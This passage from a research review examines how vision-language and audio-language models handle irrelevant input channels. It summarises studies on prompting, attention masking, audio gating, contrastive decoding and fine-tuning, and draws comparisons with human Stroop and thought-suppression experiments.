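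Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied conflicts between a prompt and what a model remembers from training. Models tended to use the prompt's information when the text named the subject, but fell back on memory when a picture showed it. Reasoning did not appear to close this gap. The researchers suggest that a model takes longer to recognise something in a picture than in text, and has already begun to recall the answer from training by then.

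A model's own reasoning can also be a channel it fails to ignore. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let 15 open models reason about a picture, then replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer. They also added a sentence to the model's reasoning, such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. In a second version, they put the request to look again in a new user message instead.

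| Qwen3-VL-235B version | New picture alone | Model's own reminder | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| With extended reasoning | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The reasoning version did worse after its own reminder, and its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of its earlier reasoning. A request from the user restored almost all of its accuracy, so it could still use the new picture. Shi and colleagues also found that attention to the picture rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own reminder.

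The results show that when a model writes that it will check a picture, this is poor evidence that it has done so. They do not show that reasoning generally makes models worse at following instructions about channels. Pictures do not normally change while a model is reasoning, so the model has some grounds for trusting what it has already written, and a message from the user may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

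### Does naming a distraction make it stronger?

People who try not to think of something may think of it more. In a 1987 experiment, Wegner and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud and ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. People told to avoid the thought kept having it. When later told to think of the bear, they did so more often than people who were told to think of it from the start.

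Wegner explained such ironic effects with two mental processes. One is an effortful search for other thoughts, while the other checks for the forbidden thought, which helps keep it active. The checking takes little effort, so it continues when a person is tired or busy, and suppression can then backfire.

In Wegner's experiment, the white bear comes to mind because the experimenter mentions it, whereas a caption is in the input whether or not the instruction refers to it. "Ignore the caption" names the channel but not its content. "Ignore the word green" is closer to Wegner's experiment because it repeats the distracting word in the prompt.

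Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in text models. They trained probes to detect a concept in a model's vectors, then compared prompts that prohibited the concept, mentioned it normally or left it out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the concept was easier to detect after a prohibition than when the prompt left it out, even though the model avoided the word. But at the last token of the prompt, this signal weakened in later layers, and it was stronger after a normal mention. The prohibition therefore weakened the model's representation of the concept without removing it, which resembles attenuation more than an ironic effect.

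In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of an ironic effect in models. They told nine open text models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the word would come next. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest added text, though GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or no increase. But any recently mentioned word may be more likely to recur, whether or not the prompt prohibits it. The results would be more convincing if the word were also more likely after a prohibition than after an ordinary mention at the same distance.

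Neither study used pictures or sound. The Stroop results from Qwen2-VL are also inconclusive, because some prompts that mentioned the written word scored higher than prompts that did not, and others scored lower. Researchers could test the idea with the purple frog by comparing "use only the picture" with the same request plus "ignore the word green". A third prompt would mention the word "green" without telling the model to ignore it. If the second prompt produced more "green" answers than the third, the instruction to ignore the word would itself be hurting performance.

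### How far instructions work

The LoRA scores roughly indicate how well Dassen and colleagues' small models could perform with effective control. By that measure, the plain instruction achieved about 27% of the possible improvement in FLIP for pictures and 63% for captions. Instructions clearly have an effect, but in these models they are much less dependable for pictures than for text.

The prompt's wording also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced their original prompt with one that treated both sources as equal, the difference between how Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded to degraded text and to degraded pictures fell from 0.81 to 0.06 on their scale. The difference remained in four other models, but changed in size in three of them. Prompts for naming ink colours and the focusing sentence for audio gave similarly uneven results.

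A better English sentence might close some of the gap between the plain instruction and the learned word. Training the learned word is in effect an automatic search for better wording, but it can also find vectors that match no existing word. People who write prompts have to search by trial and error, and a sentence that works for one model or task may not work for another.

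## Blocking or weakening a channel inside the model

Instructing a model to ignore a channel leaves the filtering to the model. Engineers can also intervene directly by blocking the channel's tokens, weakening its signal or adjusting the scores of possible answers. Evaluations of these methods need to measure both how much they reduce spillover when the channel is irrelevant and how much they reduce accuracy when the task needs the channel.

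The limiting case is the full mask described earlier. It has the same effect as deleting the channel, as long as the remaining tokens keep the positions they would have had without it. Spillover is then zero by construction. But if the task needs the channel, the model can only guess, so someone or something must first decide whether to block it.

### Why a mask in the later layers leaks

Masking a channel only from a middle layer onwards doesn't remove the information other tokens have already taken from it. Suppose a model has four layers, one image token and one question token. The image token holds the value 1, which represents the picture's content, and the question token starts at 0. In each layer, the question token's new value is 80% of its previous value plus 20% of the image token's.

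| After layer | No mask | Mask from layer 3 | Mask in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0 |

The late mask stops the question token from absorbing more of the picture, but the token already holds 61% of the final amount. Real layers do more than average values, and later ones could discard this content, but the mask doesn't cause them to.

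Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found this kind of transfer in Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the model on two pictures with the same question and copied the text tokens' vectors from one run into the other. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the answer matched the picture the copied vectors came from in 98% of synthetic examples and 91% of natural ones, even though the image tokens still came from the other picture. The spatial information had moved into the text tokens in the middle layers, after which changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer.

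When the model had to name an object, it normally took the answer directly from the image tokens. When the researchers blocked that route, the image information reached the answer through the question's tokens instead, and the model remained accurate. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted some of the information to the second route. A mask that blocks image information with one prompt may therefore fail to block it with another.

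Research on saving computation provides further evidence against late masks. *HiDrop* reports almost no loss when LLaVA-1.5-7B discards all its image tokens after layer 24, and *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that discarding them from layer 26 changed accuracy on a set of picture questions only from 61.95% to 61.91%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the point at which image tokens could be safely discarded was around layer 20 for general questions but layer 27 for reading text in pictures, according to *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025). *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that discarding them early harmed picture descriptions most. Discarding image tokens late loses little accuracy because the text tokens already hold what the model needs from the picture. For the same reason, a late mask would be a poor filter. However, these studies used relevant pictures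 and did not measure spillover.

In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) measured the leak through other tokens directly. They asked models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. Just before the model named the fruit, they blocked attention to the picture in one of two ways. "Lazy" blocking applied only to the token producing the name, while "total" blocking applied to every token after the picture. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named 64.9% of the fruits correctly without blocking, 33.4% with lazy blocking and 15.0% with total blocking. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.3%, 46.7% and 28.5%. Two smaller models did not follow this pattern, and the smallest did better with total than with lazy blocking.

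Blocking a channel that the task needs can also increase spillover from another channel. When the picture was blocked, the smallest model used words from the arithmetic problem in more than half of its answers. For example, it wrote that the fruit in the image was "cats".

### Turning down the sound

In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) weakened irrelevant sound inside the model. They gave four open models typed science and general-knowledge questions, accompanied by everyday sounds or recorded speech. To choose where to weaken the sound and by how much, they multiplied the output of individual late blocks in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's audio encoder by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They settled on the 26th of 32 blocks and a factor of 0.25, and chose similarly late blocks in the other models.

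The evidence for that block is limited. On 600 questions, weakening it reduced the number of answers that changed between right and wrong from 48 to 44, while weakening a block near the end of the encoder raised the number to 49. The larger tests give better evidence that the intervention helps, but they do not show that the sound affects the model at one specific point.

Permanently weakening the sound made the models much worse at transcribing speech. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it rose from 17.74% to 98.60%. Sun and colleagues therefore built a gate that weakens the sound only when the instruction doesn't explicitly mention audio. The table shows the influence rate for science questions with everyday sounds, and the word error rate with and without permanent weakening.

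| Model | Influence rate, no gate | Influence rate, gate | Word error, normal | Word error, permanent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.19% | 6.14% | 17.74% | 98.60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 11.77% | 7.76% | 60.82% | 184.58% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 22.53% | 21.93% | 2.45% | 18.73% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 21.33% | 20.90% | 16.72% | 61.05% |

The gate lowered the influence rate in all 16 combinations of model, question set and sound, and the reduction was statistically reliable in 12 of them. The largest relative reduction in the table was 34.1%, for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so most of the measured influence remained even in the best case. The smallest was about 2%, for Voxtral, whose accuracy in that test also fell from 73.38% to 71.76%.

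The gate uses a fixed rule, with no input from the model, to decide whether the sound matters. It looks for 14 strings, including "audio", "listen" and "transcribe", in the first paragraph of the prompt, and leaves the sound at full strength if it finds one. Every transcription request in the test contained one of these strings, so transcription was exactly as good as in the original models.

The rule fails easily. Sun and colleagues tried it on 240 prompts, half of which required audio. It caught all 40 explicit requests but missed all 40 that only implied a need for audio and all 40 that expressed the need without using a listed word. It also left the sound at full strength for 40 prompts that mentioned audio only to rule it out, so "ignore the audio" would have the opposite of its intended effect. The rule matches parts of words, so "heart" would also trigger it because it contains "hear".

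Deleting the audio whenever the rule found no cue worked better than the gate. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the science questions with everyday sounds, it reduced the influence rate to 2.90% instead of 6.14% and took an average of 3.85 seconds per question instead of 7.58. Neither method affected transcription.

The 2.90% is surprising, because deleting the sound should leave no influence. The figure was the same with recorded speech, as expected if the sound was really gone. It probably reflects small differences between two runs without sound, even though the model always chose the most probable word. This baseline, which the original silence experiment lacked, suggests that about a third of the influence rate in this test had nothing to do with sound. If the baseline is subtracted from both rates, the gate removed about 39% of the remaining influence instead of 25%. The subtraction is rough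 because the two kinds of change can overlap, but even on this estimate the gate left most of the spillover in place.

### Strengthening the relevant channel

Contrastive decoding leaves every channel in place and adjusts the scores of possible answers. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with a channel removed or degraded, for example by noise. If L is an answer's score before softmax, the adjusted score is

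(1 + α) × L(normal) − α × L(degraded)

The adjusted score equals the normal score plus α times the difference that the channel made. Suppose a video with a silent soundtrack shows a hammer, and the question is whether hammering is audible. With the real soundtrack, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5. With a degraded soundtrack, they score 2.0 and 0.5, so the real soundtrack added nothing to "yes" and 1.0 to "no". With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no", so the model correctly answers "no". The video still influences the scores, but the formula gives the soundtrack enough extra weight to overcome that influence.

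The formula helps only if it strengthens the right channel. To identify that channel, *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks the model "which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" It converts the model's scores for the three answers into weights that add up to 1, which set how strongly the method emphasises each channel. It then combines the scores from four runs: with both channels intact, with only the video degraded, with only the audio degraded, and with both degraded.

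If the model is certain that only audio matters, then at the strength the researchers used, their formula reduces to

2 × L(both) + 3.5 × L(audio) + L(video) − 2.5 × L(neither)

where each label names the intact channels. If each channel adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, the audio's contribution counts 5.5 times and the video's 3 times. The video therefore keeps about 55% as much weight as the audio, even when the model is certain it is irrelevant.

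This softer approach still improved accuracy. On AVHBench, which tests whether sound makes models report things that are not visible and whether video makes them report sounds that are not there, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 76.9% to 81.6%. On another benchmark, VideoLLaMA2-AV rose from 73.5% to 81.3%, but only to 78.7% when the method used only the branch of the formula with the largest weight. The same model's accuracy on three general benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points, so there was no sign that the method hurt performance on questions that need sound and video. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the model needs four runs for every token it writes.

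Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, tested whether models also rely on the right channel. They replaced one channel of a video at a time, much as FLIP and STAY do with pictures and captions. Their sensitivity score, like FLIP, requires a correct answer both before and after the required channel changes. Their other score is the share of answers that change when only the irrelevant channel changes, whether or not the first answer was right.

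Their method first has the model classify the question, without seeing or hearing the video, as needing audio, video, both, the relation between them, or neither. It then measures how much the required channel changes an answer's log-probability compared with the question alone, and adds that change to the normal score. For a question about sound, the calculation is roughly

log p(answer with both) + [log p(answer with audio) − log p(answer with neither)]

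If the channels' effects add up, the audio counts twice and the video once. The full method also corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers, using 100 questions without their correct answers.

Across three models, this raised sensitivity on audio questions from 28.0% to 58.3% and reduced unwanted changes from 26.3% to 9.2%. On video questions, sensitivity rose from 60.0% to 70.1% and unwanted changes fell from 7.7% to 3.9%. These results are stronger evidence of filtering than accuracy alone, because the models responded more to the required channel and less to the other.

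The method also caused less delay than Chung and colleagues'. On average, the first token of an answer took 1.5 times as long as normal, compared with 2.6 times for the earlier method.

Ra and colleagues also compared it with giving Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only the channel that the classifier chose, or both channels when the classifier judged both necessary. In the table, CMM is the second benchmark on which Chung and colleagues tested their method, and the last two columns cover questions about musical performances.

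| Method | AVHBench | CMM | Music | Hard music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 76.2% | 82.2% | 64.5% | 31.9% |
| Only the chosen channel or channels | 81.7% | 88.3% | 65.4% | 37.0% |
| Chosen evidence strengthened | 81.9% | 89.2% | 67.1% | 40.5% |
| Wrong evidence strengthened | 75.4% | 82.1% | 59.5% | 36.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, deletion achieved nearly all the gain, and the deleted channel could not affect the answer. Strengthening was more useful on the music questions, perhaps because it still helps the model somewhat when the classifier chooses wrongly. But on the hard music questions, even strengthening the wrong evidence beat the normal answer by 4.9 points, so more than half of the 8.6-point gain may not depend on choosing the right channel.

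A rule based on explicit words in the question did almost exactly as well as the model's own classification. Questions in these benchmarks often specify sound or vision, so they are a weak test of whether a model can work out which channel it needs.

### Doubts about contrastive decoding

Critics argue that contrastive decoding's apparent success in picture models is misleading. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) makes this case for a popular test that asks whether objects are in a picture. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes gains to always choosing the most probable word and finds that the correction is unrelated to whether the model has invented an object. *CONCOR* (2026) adds that a general shift towards one response can distort such tests.

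Ra and colleagues' results answer some of these objections. They made every method choose the most probable word, so differences in word selection cannot explain the results. Their method also raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 78.8% to 84.7% and reduced the rate of false "yes" answers from 23.6% to 19.3%, whereas a shift towards "yes" would have raised both. But an older method that contrasts normal and corrupted input scored slightly lower on AVHBench than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's normal answers (75.3% against 76.2%). The criticism may well apply, then, to contrastive methods that do not first identify the required channel.

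### Boosting attention at the right moment

A model may need different channels at different points in a single response. Gupta and colleagues gave models pictures with captions that misstated the relative positions of two objects, and asked the models to report what the picture showed and then what the caption said. Deleting either channel would make half the task impossible.

They multiplied the attention weights on one channel, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. The strength they used for LLaVA-OneVision-7B increases a channel's share about elevenfold, so a picture with 5% of the attention would get 55%. Everything else would fall from 95% to 45%, so boosting one channel also weakens the others. They boosted the picture just as the model began to write the spatial relation shown in the picture, and the caption just as it began to write the relation given in the caption. For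 comparison, they also boosted the picture throughout the response.

| Model | No boost | Picture boosted throughout | Relevant channel boosted at the right moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

Boosting the picture throughout lowered accuracy even in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had attended more to the caption when describing the picture. The share of its responses that got both relations right fell from 54.1% to 12.9% for captions and from 24.3% to 15.1% for pictures. The well-timed boost helped this model most and Qwen2.5-VL-7B least, probably because the Qwen model already attended to the right channel at the right time.

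The method depends on knowing which channel the model needs for the next word. Gupta and colleagues knew this because they had specified the response format, with the picture's relation always first. They chose the channel for the model, just as the experimenters chose the steering direction in the WhatIfVis experiments. In a free-form answer, something other than a fixed format would have to detect when the model needs a different channel.

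### When the task needs part of a channel

A gate that acts on a whole channel cannot help when that channel carries both relevant and irrelevant material. Suppose a user asks for a transcript of one speaker in a noisy café. The word "transcript" doesn't contain any of the strings in Sun and colleagues' rule, so the gate would weaken the speaker's voice along with the noise. If the user wrote "transcribe", the gate would leave both at full strength. The model would need to separate speech from noise before any gate could treat them differently.

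Questions that need both sound and video are also difficult, because strengthening both channels helps only slightly and a wrong decision about what a question needs can cancel that benefit. On 2,124 hard music questions that people had labelled as needing both, Ra and colleagues' method scored 40.16% when it strengthened both channels and 38.79% when it strengthened only the video. On the 1,786 questions that the model itself had classified this way, strengthening both scored 38.19%, slightly below the 38.63% for strengthening only the video.

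Some newer methods select within channels. Ding, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Modalities Are Equal*, trained a system with two kinds of gate, both controlled by the instruction. One weights entire streams, such as video and sound, and the other weights individual tokens within a stream by how much attention they receive from the instruction's tokens. The token weights add up to 1 within each stream, so at this step, unlike in ordinary softmax attention, a stream gains no advantage from having more tokens.

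The system adds the weighted material to the original instead of replacing it. This limits the damage if a gate gives too little weight to something the task needs, but irrelevant material always gets through. Ding and colleagues report better answers than those from systems that combine the streams in a fixed way, but this comparison doesn't measure how much irrelevant material still affects the answers.

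*Layers, Sinks, and Scaling* (2026) uses a more selective method that picks out relevant sentences and a crop of the picture for the model to use. It decides separately for text and pictures whether to intervene, by comparing each question's score with the median for earlier questions. With a steady mix of questions, it would therefore intervene about half the time, regardless of how many questions needed it.

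Both methods use the model's attention to judge which parts of a channel matter, so they can fail when that attention is misplaced. In the tests with altered street signs, a false place name looked like good evidence of where a photograph was taken. A gate guided by attention could easily select the sign and strengthen its influence.

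## Training models to disregard a channel

The methods in the previous section need a rule, a classifier or an experimenter to select the relevant channel. Training could in principle teach a model to select it without one, but the models described so far were still easy to distract after extensive multimodal training.

### What ordinary training rewards

One explanation is that ordinary training seldom rewards a model for ignoring a channel. The picture and sound of a video usually support the same answer. Ma and Lin (2026) point out in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* that a model trained to identify which instrument is playing can recognise a cello by sight and earn the full reward without using the sound. Chen and colleagues also note that most training data are built on the assumption that the channels agree. Some developers add text-only examples to preserve a model's language skills,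 but these contain no picture to ignore.

To measure how far models rely on the wrong channel, Ma and Lin took pairs of clips with opposite answers to the same question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and combined each picture with each soundtrack. They then computed the model's yes-or-no margin for all four combinations. Suppose the margins were these:

| | Cello heard | No cello heard |
|---|---|---|
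| Cello visible | 3 | 1 |
| No cello visible | −1 | −3 |

Swapping the sound shifts the margin by 2 and swapping the picture shifts it by 4, so the picture accounts for 4 / (2 + 4), or 67%, of the combined effect. This share should be zero on a question about sound.

In the two model families that Ma and Lin tested, it was close to 50%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it generates, did not solve the problem. When the rewards were for correct and properly formatted answers, the picture's effect grew about twice as much as the sound's. The researchers also tried rewards meant to encourage use of the right channel. In three versions, another model judged how well the trained model had described its input, and all three increased the picture's effect. These results fit the explanation, because when both channels support the same answer, a model earns the same reward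 for a correct answer whether it used the sound or the picture.

### Adding material to ignore

Cai and colleagues tested whether a model learns to ignore a channel when training encourages this. They define prediction-change rate as the share of questions on which the model picks a different option when only the irrelevant channel changes, but their results tables list accuracy instead.

The experiment used the irrelevant material described earlier, pairing questions about photographs with unrelated facts or false descriptions, and text questions with unrelated or blank pictures. The "original" version of each text question came with a picture of random pixels, so for these questions the experiment compares two irrelevant pictures rather than a picture and no picture.

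False descriptions lowered scores by far the most. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 97.0% without added text, 95.9% with unrelated facts and 57.4% with false descriptions. Larger models were mostly less affected. With false descriptions, LLaVA-Next scored 31.6% at 7 billion parameters and 93.1% at 110 billion. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and much smaller model, scored 98.1%.

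The training method minimises a loss with three parts:

total loss = supervised loss + adversarial loss + λ × consistency loss

The supervised loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Cai and colleagues computed it on original questions, on copies of them with irrelevant material added, and on ordinary questions that need both the picture and the text.

The adversarial loss trained the model to answer correctly despite small amounts of noise in the vectors of the irrelevant channel's tokens. The noise started out random and was adjusted in the direction that most increased the model's error. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was adjusted twice, and no number in a vector could change by more than 0.001. A mask kept the noise out of the relevant channel. Without the mask, the model's average on three general benchmarks was 61.5% instead of 66.8%.

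The consistency loss compares the model's probabilities for the original question, p, with those for the altered one, q. One version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible tokens of

p × log(p / q)

Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 after someone adds a false description. The model still answers correctly, but the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the probabilities had not changed, the loss would be zero. This term therefore penalises a shrinking margin before the model starts answering incorrectly.

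### Ordinary and perturbed training compared

These are the accuracies on Caltech-101 with false descriptions:

| Model | Before | Ordinary visual-question training | Perturbed examples added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 46.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77.4% | 80.2% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 17.5% | 23.1% | 56.1% | 99.0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 51.0% | 11.6% | 13.8% | 98.8% |
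| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.2% | 95.7% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Cai and colleagues usually report the lower of the scores for false descriptions and unrelated facts, which gives slightly different figures, such as 98.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with perturbed examples and 98.3% for InstructBLIP-7B with the full method. The 51.0% for InstructBLIP-13B comes from their survey of untrained models. Their training comparison lists 77.4% for the same model, but all of its starting scores there match LLaVA-1.5-13B's, which looks like a copying error.

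Ordinary training made three of the five models worse at ignoring the false text and two slightly better. This roughly fits the incentive argument, which implies that ordinary training doesn't reliably improve this ability, not that it always does harm. Training on perturbed examples worked better than ordinary training in every model, though by only 2 points in InstructBLIP-13B.

When Cai and colleagues added only the consistency loss to the perturbed examples, the smaller InstructBLIP model rose from 56.1% to 99.6% and the larger one from 13.8% to 99.5%. The effect of the adversarial loss is harder to judge because the paper gives two figures for the smaller model trained with it but without the consistency loss, 49.2% in one table and 85.2% in another.

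Some of the gain may come from practice with the questions, because the perturbed training set also contained thousands of examples from the same sources as the test, while the ordinary set did not. This clearly happened on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 81.0% with an unrelated photograph, but it also rose from 62.4% to 81.8% with random pixels. The gap between the two shrank from 6.0 points to 0.8, so better filtering explains only about five of the 25 points gained with the photograph. Practice is a less likely explanation for Caltech-101, where LLaVA already recognised 97% of the objects.

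### Noise and pictures the model has not seen

A model might learn to ignore only the kinds of distraction it has seen in training. Cai and colleagues therefore tested screenshots of unrelated apps and garbled text from scanned documents. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.9% on OpenBookQA with random pixels and 69.3% with screenshots. Screenshots lowered accuracy about twice as much as an unrelated photograph did, perhaps because they contain words. Training on perturbed examples alone left a gap of 4.4 points between random pixels and screenshots, while the full method left a gap of 0.2 points.

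New subject matter was harder. Food-101 consists of photographs of dishes, and the training set had none of them. These are the scores with false descriptions, followed by the trained models' scores without them:

| Model | Before | Perturbed examples | Full method | Full method, no added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.0% | 40.2% | 69.0% | 92.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 18.7% | 38.4% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
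| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |

Training on perturbed examples almost stopped false descriptions from misleading LLaVA about Caltech-101 objects, but it raised the model's score on dishes by only 9 points. Even with the full method, a false description lowered that score by 23 points. The near-perfect scores on Caltech-101 therefore overstate how well the model learned to ignore misleading text in general.

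### Reasoning and instructions as substitutes

Prompting a model to work out for itself what to ignore does not seem to remove the need for training. Cai and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt that asked what the image showed, what the question was and whether any parts were misleading. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on Caltech-101 with false descriptions fell from 57.4% to 36.0%. Its score without added text also fell, from 97.0% to 80.9%, so the prompt seems to have disrupted the model in general. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with false descriptions fell less, from 97.2% to 92.5%.

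R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to reason, scored 84.7% with false descriptions, compared with the original's 97.2%. Its written reasoning sometimes described the added material as irrelevant, but often used it as evidence. On text questions with an unrelated photograph, the two models were equally accurate.

In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with training across seven open models. The answer to each of their questions is in either the picture or the caption, but not both. They checked this with other models and, for a sample of questions, with human judges. They object that earlier work, including Cai and colleagues', did not verify this for each question. Their distraction rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the picture alone but incorrectly when an irrelevant caption is added.

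| Method | Generated questions | Questions with tempting human-written captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 27.4% |
| Warning that the caption may be irrelevant | 8.3% | 29.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.0% | 31.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Training | 3.7% | 13.6% |

Zhou and colleagues trained the model with LoRA on questions that needed the picture, with the caption missing or altered to suggest a wrong option. They also included questions that needed the caption, and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on those. On a third set of questions, taken from existing benchmarks, the distraction rate fell by 29%. General accuracy changed by an average of 0.1 points.

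Those results depend on applying the training at half strength. Engineers can multiply LoRA's changes by any number before adding them to a model's weights. Distraction was lowest at multipliers of 0.5 to 0.75 and rose again above that range. At 1.5, one model lost 10.3 points of general accuracy.

Two commercial models did well on the human-written captions without this training, with distraction rates of 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both were also good at answering from the picture alone, and the open models that were better at this were less easily distracted. A model can therefore become harder to distract just by becoming surer of the right answer, without learning when to ignore a caption.

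### Gating or a fixed bias

A model can show less interference because it filters out a channel only when the task makes that channel irrelevant (task-gated filtering), or because it discounts the channel on every task (a fixed bias). In Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network, the task unit provides gating, whereas practice strengthens a pathway regardless of the task. A test can distinguish task-gated filtering from a fixed bias only if the model must use a channel on some questions and disregard it on others.

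Training on pictures alone can weaken a model's general ability without teaching it to ignore text. Cai and colleagues tested VLMClassifier, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify pictures. It scored about 36% on two general benchmarks of questions about pictures, compared with about 64% for the original LLaVA. The more harmful kind of added text lowered its accuracy on the multiple-choice photograph questions from about 15% to zero. A second version, also trained on LLaVA's ordinary instruction data, did no better, so the narrow training set may not be the only cause of these failures.

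Cai and colleagues' method seems to produce gating for pictures. The trained models largely ignored pictures on text questions but still used them on picture questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on the general benchmarks rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. The evidence is weaker for captions. All the text that the training added to photographs was irrelevant or false, so a model could do well by distrusting any statement before a picture question. A fairer test would add true statements that the model needed, such as the name of a person in the photograph.

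The training Chen and colleagues designed for MMA-Bench keeps a model from learning to always ignore sound or always ignore pictures. They took 1,207 videos whose sound matched the picture and made ten more versions of each with sounds from other categories, for a total of 13,277 videos. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer two questions about each video, one about what was visible and one about what was audible.

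On a video with a swapped soundtrack, the two questions have different right answers. A model that always follows one channel can get only one right, so its two accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%. Before training, the model's accuracies added up to 84%. After training, they were 94.4% and 79.8%, so it must have answered both questions correctly for at least 74% of the videos.

| Question and model | Other channel matches | Other channel removed | Other channel conflicts |
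|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, before training | 76.7% | 71.5% | 58.7% |
| Picture, after training | 94.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Sound, before training | 46.6% | 33.7% | 25.2% |
| Sound, after training | 88.1% | 82.5% | 79.8% |

After training, the sound hardly affected answers about the picture. The picture still had some effect on answers about the sound, which scored 8 points lower when the picture conflicted with the sound than when it matched.

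Chen and colleagues also removed the channel that the question asked about. When a video's audio was removed, the model still named the original sound 54.4% of the time before training and 16.2% afterwards. A lower rate is better, because the model can only get the right answer by guessing from the picture.

The training only partly carried over to text. Although it included no false captions, it raised the model's accuracy with them from 37.8% to 91.9% on questions about the picture and from 12.0% to 28.6% on questions about sound. With 10,000 random text tokens after the question, accuracy on sound was 34.8% before training and 28.4% after. Without those tokens, the trained model scored 88.1%, so they lowered its accuracy by 60 points, compared with 12 before training.

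Ma and Lin trained a model on all four combinations of picture and sound from each pair of clips and took the right answer from whichever channel the question named. Within each set of four, the irrelevant channel predicts the answer no better than chance. On held-out questions about sound, the picture's share of the effect fell from 56% to 22%. On questions about the picture, the sound's share also fell, from 29% to 13%, so the model had not simply learned to give pictures less weight. It also improved by 7.2 points on a test it had not been trained on, which requires using both channels to judge whether sound and picture match.

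The training examples had to include conflicts. When Ma and Lin instead removed a channel from some examples, the picture's share remained about twice as high as with the full set of combinations. Training the model to report a mismatch worked no better. The improvement from the full set lasted through 8,274 further steps of reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had not produced it.

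Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, build gates into the trained components themselves. They divide LoRA's changes into groups intended for different kinds of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance and sound quality. The instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group:

new weights = original weights + sum of (gate × group's changes)

Each gate's influence was measured by how strongly the probability of the right answer responded to small changes in that gate. When the instruction favoured relevant evidence, the response was 0.184 for the relevant groups and 0.071 for groups associated with misleading shortcuts, such as the colours of a film poster when the task is to identify the genre. When the instruction was to ignore the relevant evidence, the response was 0.069 for the relevant groups and 0.153 for the shortcut groups.

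Gating should produce this reversal, but the training partly guaranteed it. When an instruction favoured shortcuts, Chung and colleagues trained the model towards answers that another model had produced from those shortcuts. The result shows that an instruction can control the added components, which are all they measured. The original model, which they left unchanged, can still use every channel, so irrelevant material may still affect the answer.

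### How this compares with practice in people

Practice also changes what distracts people, but the effect looks more like a shift in bias between channels than a general improvement in ignoring them. In MacLeod and Dunbar's study, practice at naming shapes reversed the interference between shapes and colours. After eight days of naming ink colours, Stroop's students were better at ignoring words but temporarily worse at ignoring ink colours when they read. By contrast, the training on MMA-Bench made Qwen2.5-Omni better at ignoring both sound and pictures.

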